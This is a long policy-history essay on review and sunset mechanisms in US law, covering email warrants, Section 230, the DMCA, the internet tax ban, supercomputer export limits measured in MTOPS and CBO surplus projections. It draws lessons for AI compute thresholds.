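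Even the weaker protection was an improvement. The Senate committee doubted that the Constitution protected messages held by another company, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1976 that bank customers could not contest the disclosure of their bank's records. The Justice Department strongly supported the bill, and the American Civil Liberties Union and IBM backed its principles.

Storage then became almost free. In 2004 Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of storage for each user, which would have cost about $70,000 at 1980s prices, and told people they would never need to delete a message. If someone receives 20 emails a day and keeps them all for ten years, the warrant rule covers only the latest 3,600 of 73,000 messages, or about 5 percent. The other 95 percent are open to a subpoena. Age used to indicate that a message was abandoned, but many of these old messages are there because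 the owner wanted to keep them. Lengthening the period would have done little, since extending it from 180 days to a year would have raised the protected share only to 10 percent.

### How a court did Congress's work

While investigating Steven Warshak's herbal supplement company for fraud, the government obtained about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider without a warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states, held that customers can reasonably expect such emails to stay private. It ruled that the 1986 law was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government take them without a warrant. The court still let the evidence stand because the agents had relied on the law in good faith.

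No other federal appeals court had gone as far by 2016, but practice changed nationwide. The Justice Department soon began using warrants for email in all criminal cases and made this its policy in 2013, according to the House Judiciary Committee. The law firm ZwillGen (2017) reported that email providers also insisted on warrants.

By then hardly anyone defended the old rule. Elana Tyrangiel of the Justice Department told a 2013 House hearing that there was "no principled basis" for treating email differently after 180 days (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Elana Tyrangiel Testifies Before the U.S. House Judiciary*). Cook (2015), speaking for an association of federal prosecutors, said the rule no longer fitted the way people stored email. In April 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 for a bill to require warrants for email of any age. The bill stalled in the Senate, where, according to ZwillGen,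 members proposed amendments that its original supporters would not accept. In May 2026 PolicyRisk still described the 180-day distinction as current law (*Stored Communications Act*, 2026).

Part of the difficulty was that agencies enforcing civil laws, such as those on pollution or discrimination, cannot get criminal warrants when the conduct they investigate is not a crime, as is usually the case. The court's ruling had made this problem more pressing. The Department of Justice (2015) warned that a blanket warrant rule would put email held by providers out of these agencies' reach, even where a company had gone bankrupt and its provider had the only copies. Congress could have created a separate procedure for civil cases that required a judge's approval, but a court deciding a criminal appeal could only strike out part of the existing procedure.

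The workaround also made it easier for Congress to do nothing, much as the yearly fuel waivers did for the EPA. Most people got the protection the bill would have given them, but that protection depends on a ruling that binds only part of the country and on a policy the Justice Department could change.

### What Section 230 was for

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for an anonymous post accusing an investment firm of fraud. The court considered Prodigy a publisher because it screened its users' messages. Another court had ruled that CompuServe, a rival that did not review what it carried, was not liable. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by not screening for offensive or defamatory posts. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 of the Communications Act to remove this incentive, and Congress passed it in 1996.

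Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post, and it protects a service from liability for removing objectionable material in good faith. Exceptions include federal crimes and intellectual property. The section has no expiry date, and no one is required to review it.

Congress included findings in the section that come close to the written list of assumptions Dewar recommends. According to the findings, the internet had flourished with minimal government regulation, and online services gave users a great deal of control over the information they received, which technology might increase. One of the law's stated policies is to preserve the "vibrant and competitive free market" that existed for these services. The findings do not describe a young industry that needs shelter, although people often defend or attack the section on that basis.

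Courts soon read the section broadly. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The advertisements gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received abuse and death threats, at one point getting a call every two minutes. AOL took down the first advertisement, but more appeared. Zeran argued that AOL was at least as responsible as a bookshop, which can be liable for a libellous book once it knows what is in it.

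In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected this argument. It reasoned that services with millions of users could not investigate every complaint, and that they would delete whatever anyone objected to if a complaint alone made them liable.

### Whether the premise of Section 230 reversed

In 1996 about 40 million people used the internet, and experts predicted 200 million by 1999. Growth was expected, so the dispute is about how it affected the reasons for the law.

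*Graham Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online* (2025), a statement from the office of Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, describes giant platforms as "unregulated, immune from lawsuits" and as earning billions from advertising. Companies that large can afford lawyers and moderators. Critics also argue that the platforms' role has changed. The Washington Times (2026) reported a former House leader's view that they were once a "dumb pipe" but now use algorithms that can increase the harm to users.

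Congress wrote Section 230 for services like Prodigy that did more than carry messages, so critics are wrong to describe it as a law for "dumb pipes." The law's findings support a better argument. Congress expected technology to give users more control over what they see, but on many platforms the company's software now chooses most of it. A few firms also hold much of a market that Congress called competitive. Platforms can answer that users choose which accounts to follow or block, and can leave.

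Defenders of Section 230 argue that the court's reasoning in *Zeran* applies even more strongly to larger platforms. If AOL could not check complaints from a few million users, a platform with billions has more reason to fear liability for every post. The law also protects small forums, online shops with customer reviews, and anyone who runs a mailing list. Masnick and Beadon (2026) argue in *Section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, that the law's main benefit is to end weak cases early. Two years of legal fees may put a forum out of business even if it wins.

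Both sides are partly right because the law rests on several premises. Graham's argument about wealth is persuasive for the largest companies but barely applies to a hobbyist's forum. *Zeran*'s argument about volume applies to posts, but less clearly to a feed or an alert that the company designed. These differences suggest narrowing the law by type of conduct or size of company, which an expiry date would not do by itself.

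### Bills to end Section 230

Two bills in the Congress of 2025–26 would end Section 230. The House bill, introduced on 16 December 2025, would give it "no force or effect after December 31, 2026", according to PolicySoup's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act*. A day later, five Republicans, including Graham, and five Democrats, including Dick Durbin, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025). That bill would repeal the section two years after becoming law, according to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), a statement from Durbin's office.

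The delay would give Congress time to write a replacement. If Congress couldn't agree on one, the courts would have to decide again who is liable for a post, with the Prodigy ruling among their precedents. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports a concern that this would hurt smaller platforms most. The threat is meant to force a bargain, but large companies could probably manage without one more easily than small ones.

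Neither bill has become law as of early December 2026, and both will lapse when the Congress ends in January, which is also when Durbin retires. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported in 2026 that the Senate bill had not reached the floor. In November, Mollenkamp (2026) described in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* how senators were working on narrower measures, such as letting more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that recklessly facilitated it. Vinals Musquera, Hickey and colleagues note in *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* that bills from the three previous Congresses are no longer pending. Congress has substantially cut Section 230 only once, in 2018, and that change concerned sex trafficking.

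Courts have moved faster, as they did with email. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit let lawsuits proceed against Meta, TikTok and others over claims that their products are addictive (KPRC AM 950, *Appeals Court Allows Social Media Safety Lawsuits To Proceed*, 2026). The court held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon object that this removes the protection that mattered most, the early dismissal of lawsuits. Days later Meta asked the Supreme Court to review a similar case from Nevada (MediaPost, *Meta To SCOTUS*, 2026). A New Mexico jury had already ordered the company to pay $375 million for endangering children.

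### Copyright locks and the three-year review

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits people from breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Its drafters expected copyright owners to sell more and more works behind such locks. Some in Congress worried that the locks would also block lawful uses, such as quoting a film in a lecture, so they added a regular review of the provision, which a House committee called a "fail-safe" mechanism.

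Every three years, the Copyright Office invites the public to propose exemptions. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, consults the Commerce Department and makes recommendations to the Librarian of Congress. The Librarian then exempts particular kinds of work if the ban is hurting lawful uses of them, or is likely to in the next three years. Each exemption lapses after three years unless someone makes the case for it again.

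The process has kept up with some changes that nobody planned for in 1998. Manufacturers put software, which is also copyrighted, into telephones, cars and tractors, so a law about films and music came to restrict repairs. The Librarian granted two exemptions in 2000, neither for repairs. In later rounds the Librarian allowed owners to get past the locks on their cars and farm machinery, and in 2024 added commercial food equipment, such as the ice cream machines in fast-food restaurants.

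But the Librarian can exempt only the act of breaking a lock. A separate part of section 1201 bans making and selling tools for breaking locks, and the review cannot change it. The Librarian can therefore adjust what Hall calls the settings of a policy, but not its instrument. For example, a restaurant owner may be free to break the lock on the ice cream machine to repair it but unable to buy a device that would do so.

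Starting again every three years was also a burden for people with uncontroversial requests. In 2012 the Librarian declined to renew an exemption for unlocking newly bought mobile phones so that they would work on another network. More than 114,000 people signed a petition in protest, and Congress restored the exemption in 2014. In *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2017), the Copyright Office judged the overall structure sound but recommended permanent exemptions for some uses, including unlocking phones and certain repairs. Congress has not enacted them. Using its existing authority, the office created a short procedure for renewing exemptions that nobody seriously opposes.

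### Takedown notices with no review

Section 512 of the same act covers copyright material that users post, and adopts roughly the rule that Zeran had unsuccessfully sought a year earlier. A website that hosts users' files avoids paying damages if it promptly removes infringing material once the copyright owner sends a notice. It must also meet other conditions, such as having a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. A user who thinks the notice is mistaken can send a counter-notice. The site then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has gone to court.

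This procedure suits cases where a person finds a copy and writes to the site, and somebody there reads the letter. By 2012 Google often received requests to remove more than 250,000 search links in a week, which it said was more than in all of 2009. Copyright owners were using software to find links and send notices, and large sites were using software to process them. Owners complain that files they have had removed reappear within hours. Users complain that automated notices get lawful material removed, and that few people dare to send a counter-notice because it could lead to a lawsuit.

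No one has a legal duty to re-examine section 512, but the Copyright Office began a study in late 2015 and published it as *Section 512 of Title 17* in May 2020. The office concluded that the balance Congress had intended was "askew", to the disadvantage of copyright owners, and that some courts had been too lenient about the conditions websites must meet. It recommended no wholesale change but identified points for Congress to clarify, such as what counts as a repeat infringer. Civil liberties groups and libraries thought the office had paid too little attention to wrongful takedowns. Congress held hearings but has not revised the system.

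Large platforms have also built private systems for handling copyright claims outside the statute. YouTube's Content ID, introduced in 2007, compares uploads with a library of copyrighted works and lets the owner block a match or take the advertising income. YouTube handles far more claims through Content ID than through formal notices, but it sets the system's terms and decides which owners may use it.

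The two sections are useful to compare because the same Congress wrote them together, for the same industries. Section 1201 requires the Librarian of Congress to consider exemptions every three years and gives the Librarian the power to grant them, and each review since 2000 has produced a new set. Section 512 has no such schedule, and has had one thorough study and no amendments. Some of the difference may come from the stakes, since an exemption for ice cream machines upsets fewer people than a change in who bears the cost of piracy. Even if section 512 had been reviewed every three years, a reviewer with powers as narrow as the Librarian's could not have replaced its system of individual notices.

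### A temporary tax ban

Cox and Wyden also sponsored the Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998. For three years, it barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online trade. States that already taxed access could continue. The act did not exempt online purchases from ordinary sales tax, although many people believe it did. About a third of Americans used the internet then, and supporters feared that thousands of local tax authorities would hold back a new industry.

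Congress planned to reconsider the ban, so it set up a commission of 19 officials and business people to study the subject and report before the ban expired. The commission needed a two-thirds majority to make a formal recommendation, and in 2000 it could not get one on the main questions. Congress then had to decide without the agreed advice it was supposed to get during the three years.

| Congress acted | New expiry date | What else changed |
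|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | November 2003 | Nothing of substance |
| December 2004 | November 2007 | Wider cover for broadband over telephone lines |
| October 2007 | November 2014 | New definition of internet access |
| 2014 and 2015, several times | October 2016 | Nothing of substance |
| February 2016 | None | The older state taxes had to end by July 2020 |

The expiry dates had some effect. The 2004 renewal corrected the original wording, which had let some states tax broadband from telephone companies but not from cable companies. Without a deadline, Congress might have left that wording in place for as long as it has left the email rule. But Congress still let the ban lapse for five weeks in 2001 and for thirteen months from November 2003, then made the 2004 renewal retroactive.

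Congress never seriously tested the premise when it renewed the law. By 2016 nearly nine in ten American adults were online, and internet access was no longer a new industry that a local tax could smother. By then supporters argued instead that households needed the internet and that a tax would make it harder for poorer ones to afford. That argument has merit, but it also applies to electricity and water, which many states tax. The Congressional Budget Office expected the states that still taxed access to lose several hundred million dollars a year.

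Much of the final debate was about a separate question, whether states should be able to collect sales tax from out-of-state online shops. Some senators, including Durbin, wanted to allow this and had used the approaching deadlines as leverage for their own bill. They let the permanent ban through after the majority leader promised to take up that bill.

The sunset clause made Congress vote on the ban repeatedly, and Congress twice used the occasion to improve the definitions. But renewing the ban was easy, because internet companies and their customers wanted it and the cost fell on state budgets instead of the federal one. Congress faces a different pressure when a federal tax cut is due to expire, because extending it adds to the federal deficit.

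## Supercomputer export limits, 1993 to 2006

The closest precedent for an AI compute threshold is the limit that the United States placed on the speed of computers sold abroad. Officials wanted to limit foreign countries' ability to design weapons or break codes, but they counted arithmetic operations because that ability was harder to measure. They raised the limit seven times between 1994 and 2002, to nearly a thousand times its starting level, and switched to a different measure in 2006.

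American controls on computer exports date from the 1940s. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense, judged that the controls worked remarkably well during the Cold War. Then manufacturers around the world began making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped trying to control the first of these machines. For the fastest computers, it relied on a 1984 agreement with Japan, the other main producer. The two governments initially listed about ten models by name, then replaced the list with a numerical performance threshold in 1991.

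### A limit on speed

The limits were set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculate a computer's MTOPS from its hardware, mainly from how many operations its processors can perform each second and the length of the numbers they handle. The calculation requires no test program, so the result does not depend on software, and one formula covers very different machines. MTOPS measures speed, whereas training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

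The first limit, 195 MTOPS, was soon out of date. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it.

In January 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers by how much their use of fast computers might threaten American security.

| Tier | Examples | Rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
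| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No licence at any speed |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, Poland, South Africa | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Exports essentially banned |

Most of the later argument was about tier 3. The next table gives the general limit for 1994 and, for later years, the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3. It draws on GAO's reports and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

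| Change | Limit, MTOPS | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Up from 195 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Separate military limit continues |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | One limit for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tiers 1 and 2 merge |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Other countries' limits stay at 28,000 |

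Officials made these increases mostly because computers were getting faster, as everyone had expected. In August 2000, they predicted that computers of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, an American company would have needed a licence to sell many of them to a shop in Shanghai, and to sell any of them to the Chinese army.

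The drift was also predictable. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues forecast that computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that ran the controls, said in 1998 that the forecast had been right. Goodman and colleagues also advised the government to review the limit at least once a year, because in the past it had waited until industry pressure became intense. The government left the limit at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years and then raised it five times in thirty months.

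Even changing a number was easy to get wrong, because the regulations contained so many. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that replaced MTOPS, mentions a 500 MTOPS limit in a section on how quickly officials must process applications. Officials had repeatedly overlooked that limit when they raised the main one.

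### Clusters

A more serious problem was clustering, which means linking many ordinary computers to work on one problem. Programmers divide the problem into pieces, and each computer works on its own piece and exchanges results with the others over a network. In 2000, linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and anyone could download some of the necessary software for free.

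GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on general sale. The limit for China and Russia was then 28,000. An advisory committee had described such clusters to the Commerce Department in May 1999, when the civilian limit was still 7,000. One cluster pictured in the GAO report belonged to a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

A hypothetical example shows why setting the limit at a different number would not have helped. Suppose the limit is 28,000 MTOPS and a weapons laboratory in a tier 3 country wants 70,000. It buys twenty computers of 5,000 MTOPS each, for a total of 100,000. The computers lose 30 percent of that capacity waiting for one another, which leaves the 70,000 the laboratory wanted. None of the sales needs a licence, because each computer is below the limit.

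A limit on single machines doesn't restrict how many a buyer can purchase. If the government raised the limit to 70,000 to match what clusters can do, the laboratory could buy twenty computers of 60,000 MTOPS without a licence and link them, which would give it 840,000 after the same 30 percent loss. If the government instead lowered the limit to 4,000, it would have to license the sale of office computers, which factories in many countries produce, and the laboratory could use twenty-five slightly slower ones.

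Officials used the speed of a machine as a proxy for its owner's computing power. Once machines could be clustered, a slow machine no longer meant that its owner had little computing power. A limit on training compute avoids this gap because it counts the work of all the machines that train a model. But it has a similar gap if developers can improve a model's results with more inference compute.

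GAO collected twelve ideas for replacing or supplementing the system. One was to count the processors in a computer, but engineers could not agree on what counts as a processor. Another was to attach monitoring devices to exported machines, which would have needed the buyer's cooperation. Several experts suggested requiring a licence for any machine fast enough to join the Top500, a public list of the world's most powerful computers. This trigger would have coped well with drift, because the limit would have risen automatically as computers improved. But buyers could still have built a cluster fast enough for the list from parts that were each too slow to need a licence. By November 2005, 360 of the 500 machines on the list were clusters.

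### When a limit can work

In 1995 Goodman and colleagues had set out a way to tell whether any limit on computer speed could work. They wrote down three premises behind the controls, much as Dewar recommends for plans in general:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security can be solved properly only with very fast computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to pursue such problems.
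3. Governments can effectively control who gets the computers.

An export limit serves a purpose only if there are important uses to prevent and countries capable of them, and it works only if governments can control the machines. The study turned these premises into a lower and an upper bound for choosing a number.

The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot control. A model is hard to control if it is small and cheap and many dealers sell it in large numbers. The study assumed that a model reaches this point about two years after it goes on sale, but noted that one year might be more realistic for some. If a country of concern already has faster computers from its own factories or from other suppliers, their speed becomes the lower bound.

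The upper bound depends on what people use the computers for. Each important use has a minimum speed, below which the answer comes too late or is too rough to be useful. An air defence system, for instance, has to identify an incoming missile before it arrives. Export limits can no longer control uses whose minimum speed is below the lower bound, so the upper bound is the lowest minimum speed above the lower bound. A higher limit would let countries of concern buy a computer fast enough for that use.

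The study found that one group of military uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. These figures and the study's forecasts of the lower bound give the following range for a workable limit.

| Date | Lower bound, MTOPS | Next important group of uses | Workable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | Between 4,200 and 7,000 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | 10,000 | Between 7,600 and 10,000 |
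| By 2000 | Above 16,000 | Neither group | None, unless more demanding uses justify one |

The bounds cross when the lower bound rises above the minimum speed of every use worth preventing. No limit works after that, because one set above the lower bound would prevent none of those uses, and one set below it would apply to computers that anyone can buy. The bounds may never cross, because faster computers also make new uses possible, and some of these may need more speed than any uncontrollable machine has. But the minimum speed for an existing use tends to fall as programmers find better methods.

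The government's civilian limit of 7,000 was at the top of the workable range for 1995. GAO (1998) noted that the study concluded controls below 7,000 would become increasingly ineffective. The study forecast that the range's lower bound would pass 7,000 in 1997, which was two years before the government next raised the limit.

The bounds also showed that the controls had lost much of their original justification. Officials had long defended them as a way to hinder foreign nuclear weapons programmes and codebreaking. By 1995, computers whose export nobody could control were powerful enough for much codebreaking and for designing a first nuclear weapon. The designers of the original nuclear weapons had only slide rules and simple calculators. The study found a better case for controls in newer military uses, such as processing radar images aboard an aircraft.

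Its main weakness was that it gave little attention to clusters when calculating the lower bound, although it warned that they needed more study. It also described how clusters would make the controls fail if the industry turned from specialised machines to "basically uncontrollable building blocks" that buyers could combine.

Clusters of 70,000 MTOPS existed by 2000. Counting them puts the lower bound at two and a half times the government's limit, and above the speed needed for most of the military uses in McLoughlin and Fergusson's list, including submarine design and the simulation of nuclear blasts. Of the uses they list, only the analysis of signals from large underwater listening arrays clearly needed more. Counting clusters overstates the lower bound somewhat, because they handle some problems badly, but the comparison suggests that the lower bound had nearly reached the upper one.

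Goodman, Wolcott and Homer repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) and concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for fast computers, but had more trouble finding one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that controls could seriously delay.

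The government had not properly tested the premise about countries of concern. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that, except for nuclear weapons, officials had not worked out how particular countries might use fast computers or what speeds they would need. Goodman and colleagues had asked the intelligence agencies and got few answers.

### The reports Congress required

By 1997 some computers had reached buyers the controls were meant to stop. Russia reportedly evaded licensing to obtain sixteen IBM computers for the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. A Chinese military institute bought a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor, also reportedly without a licence, and returned it in November 1997.

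That same month, Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998. It required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Officials also had to check on these computers after delivery.

The act created a review mechanism as well. Whenever the president wanted to raise the limit, he had to send Congress a report that did at least three things:

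- describe how far computers between the old and new limits were available from other countries
- cover all the potential military uses of computers at the new limit
- assess how those uses would affect American security

These are close to the right questions, since they correspond fairly well to the three premises. But GAO repeatedly found the answers in the president's reports inadequate. The reports of February and August 2000 discussed the availability of single computers but did not mention that clusters had already passed the new limits. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the August report mentioned 22. Neither report explained how American security would be affected if Russia or China acquired computers for any one of these applications.

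The next report GAO criticised, in *Export Controls* (2002), relied mainly on a market forecast to justify raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. It predicted that ten named companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, about 190,000 MTOPS in total, and that these servers would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the companies and found that by May only Unisys was making one. Several of the others had no plans to, because they saw little demand and there was not enough software. The forecast had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not formally checked it.

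In 1997 the limit was too low because officials responded slowly to the market, but in 2002 it was too high for the machines then on sale because they acted on a forecast that turned out to be premature. The same report again contained little about military uses or security. Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen 190,000 based on the market and what they thought they could control, so they did not consider the military uses that were supposed to set an upper bound.

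The Commerce Department replied that it had reviewed the limit thoroughly. The State Department accepted that the report had shortcomings but thought its main conclusion was still right, because clustering had made fast computers impossible to control. That is a reasonable argument for ending the controls or changing the measure, but a poor one for setting the limit at 190,000, because a limit of 190,000 is no harder to evade by clustering than one of 85,000.

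The review, as Congress designed it, had two weaknesses. The president had to justify raising the limit but not keeping it, so an outdated limit could stay in force without explanation. And although GAO could criticise an inadequate report, the new limit took effect anyway. In 2002 GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring full compliance with the law before any further change.

### The change of measure

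In January 2001, President Clinton announced an increase in the limit to 85,000 MTOPS and said he supported ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard for them. He kept them because the 1998 act required it, and he recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal that requirement. In 2002, the Commerce Department told GAO that replacing or dropping MTOPS would also take a change in the law.

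In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against an amendment to repeal the act's provisions on computers. The executive branch could still change the threshold fairly easily, but it believed it needed Congress to change the metric. The Librarian of Congress faces a similar limit with copyright locks, because the Librarian can exempt a repair but cannot legalise the tool for it.

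In 2004 the Commerce Department brought together experts from government and industry, as GAO had recommended four years earlier, and they agreed on a new formula. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted it in December 2005. In February 2006 the president sent Congress the report that the 1998 act required, and the Bureau of Industry and Security published the new rule that April.

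The formula, called adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on long numbers with fractional parts, which much scientific work requires. MTOPS had also counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors can do quickly to handle sound and pictures, so it could overstate those processors' usefulness for science by up to a factor of two. The new formula then multiplies a computer's speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which are specialised chips that perform the same operation on a whole list of numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors.

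The bureau set the limit for tier 3 at 0.75 weighted teraflops, a teraflop being a trillion such calculations per second. The weight was 0.9 for vector computers and 0.3 for computers with ordinary processors, so a vector computer needed a licence above about 0.83 unweighted teraflops and an ordinary one above 2.5. The bureau said the level took account of the clusters that China already had on the Top500 list.

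Under the new measure, a Chinese laboratory could still link as many small machines into a cluster as it liked. The Defense Department told GAO that controls could not stop an adversary from doing military computing and could only limit its access to the most efficient and reliable machines. In Hall's terms, the government had changed the instrument and also settled for a smaller goal. It adopted the new measure more than five years after GAO reported that clusters had made the old one ineffective, and it raised the old limit twice more in the meantime.

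Since the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for tier 3 countries, often with extensive conditions on their use. Under the rule, 28 of them would no longer have needed a licence, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). GAO again found that the president's report did not meet the requirements of the 1998 act. The Defense Department answered that a complete analysis of military uses was impractical because there were too many uses and computers changed too quickly. The department may have been right, but GAO pointed out that nobody had asked Congress to relax the requirement.

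The review continued after a new measure replaced MTOPS. In June 2016 the president sent Congress another report under the same act to justify a higher limit in that measure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

### Did the controls buy time?

The controls may still have been useful, because building a cluster is easier than running one well. The companies that sold complete supercomputers also supplied software to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data. Without it, staff had to do this by hand. An analysis by Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, found that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers of 2000. In 2001, a Defense Department analysis also concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine.

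Some calculations are also hard to divide among the computers in a cluster. If each part constantly depends on the others, the computers spend much of their time waiting for one another's results. Clusters can also be physically unsuited to military equipment. A room full of workstations will not fit in a surveillance aircraft, uses too much electricity and may fail when the aircraft vibrates. For uses like these, a limit on single machines could still keep a valuable capability out of reach.

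Delaying an adversary may be worthwhile even if it eventually succeeds. Goodman and colleagues argued that the United States benefits when potential adversaries have to spend more money and time to get the same computing power and are less sure of the result. The Department of Energy concluded in 2001 that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would help Chinese designers find gaps in their nuclear weapons programme. Faster machines would let them do more studies before a full-scale test. If so, each year that China lacked such machines mattered, and raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS gave up some of that advantage.

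There are two reasons for caution. First, skilled labour was plentiful and cheap in India and China, so running a cluster by hand was less of a burden there than in California. Second, the government often didn't know where exported computers had gone. In January 2002 it had about 700 overdue checks in China, where the authorities decided when inspectors could visit. Some of these checks, though, were for computers too old to matter.

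The controls probably also cost companies little, at least in later years. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, although companies complained that they would lose sales to foreign competitors. In the 2004 financial year, all the applications to sell computer equipment, technology and software to China were worth about $35 million, compared with total American computer exports of $24 billion in 2004. These figures leave out sales that companies never attempted because of the rules, and the burden was heavier in the 1990s, when the limit was closer to the performance of ordinary workstations.

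The controls probably delayed some military work, but there is no good estimate of how much. Making one would have required knowing which foreign laboratories needed which computers and what they used instead. The 1998 study found that the American government was not collecting that information systematically.

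## The American budget surplus and the fear of having no debt, 2000 to 2013

The federal budget is far better documented than the supercomputer limits, because the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes a ten-year projection every year, explains how uncertain it is, and later works out why the result differed from the projection.

In 1998 the federal government took in more than it spent for the first time since 1969. By 2000 the yearly surplus had reached $236 billion. The Treasury was using the money to reduce the debt held by the public, which excludes what the government owes to its own funds, such as the Social Security trust funds. That debt had fallen by $363 billion in three years, to $3.4 trillion.

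On 31 January 2001, CBO's deputy director told senators that the budget surplus would grow from $281 billion in 2001 to $889 billion in 2011 (Anderson 2001, *The Budget and Economic Outlook*). By 2006 the surpluses would be large enough to pay off all the debt the Treasury could redeem. Some debt would remain, because owners of savings bonds and long-term bonds did not have to sell them back early. After 2008, the government would have more money saved than it owed.

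The projection's main assumptions were that productivity would keep growing by about 2.5 percent a year and that Congress would leave the tax and spending laws alone. Productivity had grown by about 1.5 percent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, and roughly twice as fast since then. CBO did not expect Congress to leave the laws alone, but it makes this assumption every year to give lawmakers a fixed baseline for measuring what a new law would cost.

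CBO was open about the uncertainty in its projections. Anderson described the outlook as a fan of possible results, narrow at first and wider each year. The fan included a small chance of a deficit in 2006 even if the law did not change. CBO's projection for the coming year typically missed by about 1 percent of national output, even leaving out the effect of new laws. It had made ten-year projections only since 1992, so it could not yet say how accurate they were.

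CBO also modelled a pessimistic case, in which productivity growth fell back to 1.5 percent and the cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, grew one percentage point a year faster than expected. The ten-year surplus outside Social Security and Medicare, projected at $2.7 trillion, then became a deficit of $0.6 trillion. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Surpluses or Deficits* (2001) drew attention to this case, which CBO called "well within the range of uncertainty".

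Even the range in CBO's fan chart was probably too narrow. A year later, CBO noted that its record of past errors covered a period with only two recessions, while the country had had nine since the Second World War. Allowing for the longer history made the fan about a third wider by the fifth year of the projection.

### Why officials feared a country without debt

In 2000 the economist Jason Seligman wrote most of a government paper called "Life After Debt", on what would happen if the United States paid off all its debt. It was meant for President Clinton's last annual economic report, but Seligman's superiors found it too speculative and too politically sensitive, and never published it. An NPR programme later obtained a copy through a freedom of information request and told the story in *What If We Paid Off The Debt*.

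One difficulty was Social Security, which invests its spare payroll taxes in Treasury bonds. Without bonds, it would have to invest the money elsewhere, perhaps in shares, and somebody would have to choose which ones. Seligman concluded that the government should reduce the debt but not eliminate it.

Paying off the debt would also remove the benchmark that lenders use to price other loans. Fleming (2000), in *Financial Market Implications of the Federal Debt Paydown*, explained that lenders use Treasury interest rates for this purpose because investors regard Treasury securities as free of default risk and can trade huge amounts of them quickly. About $500 billion of American mortgages, for instance, had rates tied to the yield on one-year Treasury debt.

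Fleming, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, could already point to trouble with this one-year debt. Because it had less to borrow, the Treasury announced in February 2000 that it would sell its one-year bill every thirteen weeks instead of every four. Dealers had sold bills they did not yet own, probably without foreseeing how scarce the bills would become. On 31 May, a dealer borrowing a bill overnight had to lend cash in exchange at 2.25 percent, when the usual rate was about 6.4 percent. The scarcity also pushed down the bill's yield. A bond strategist estimated that some homeowners were paying 0.35 of a percentage point less on their mortgages as a result.

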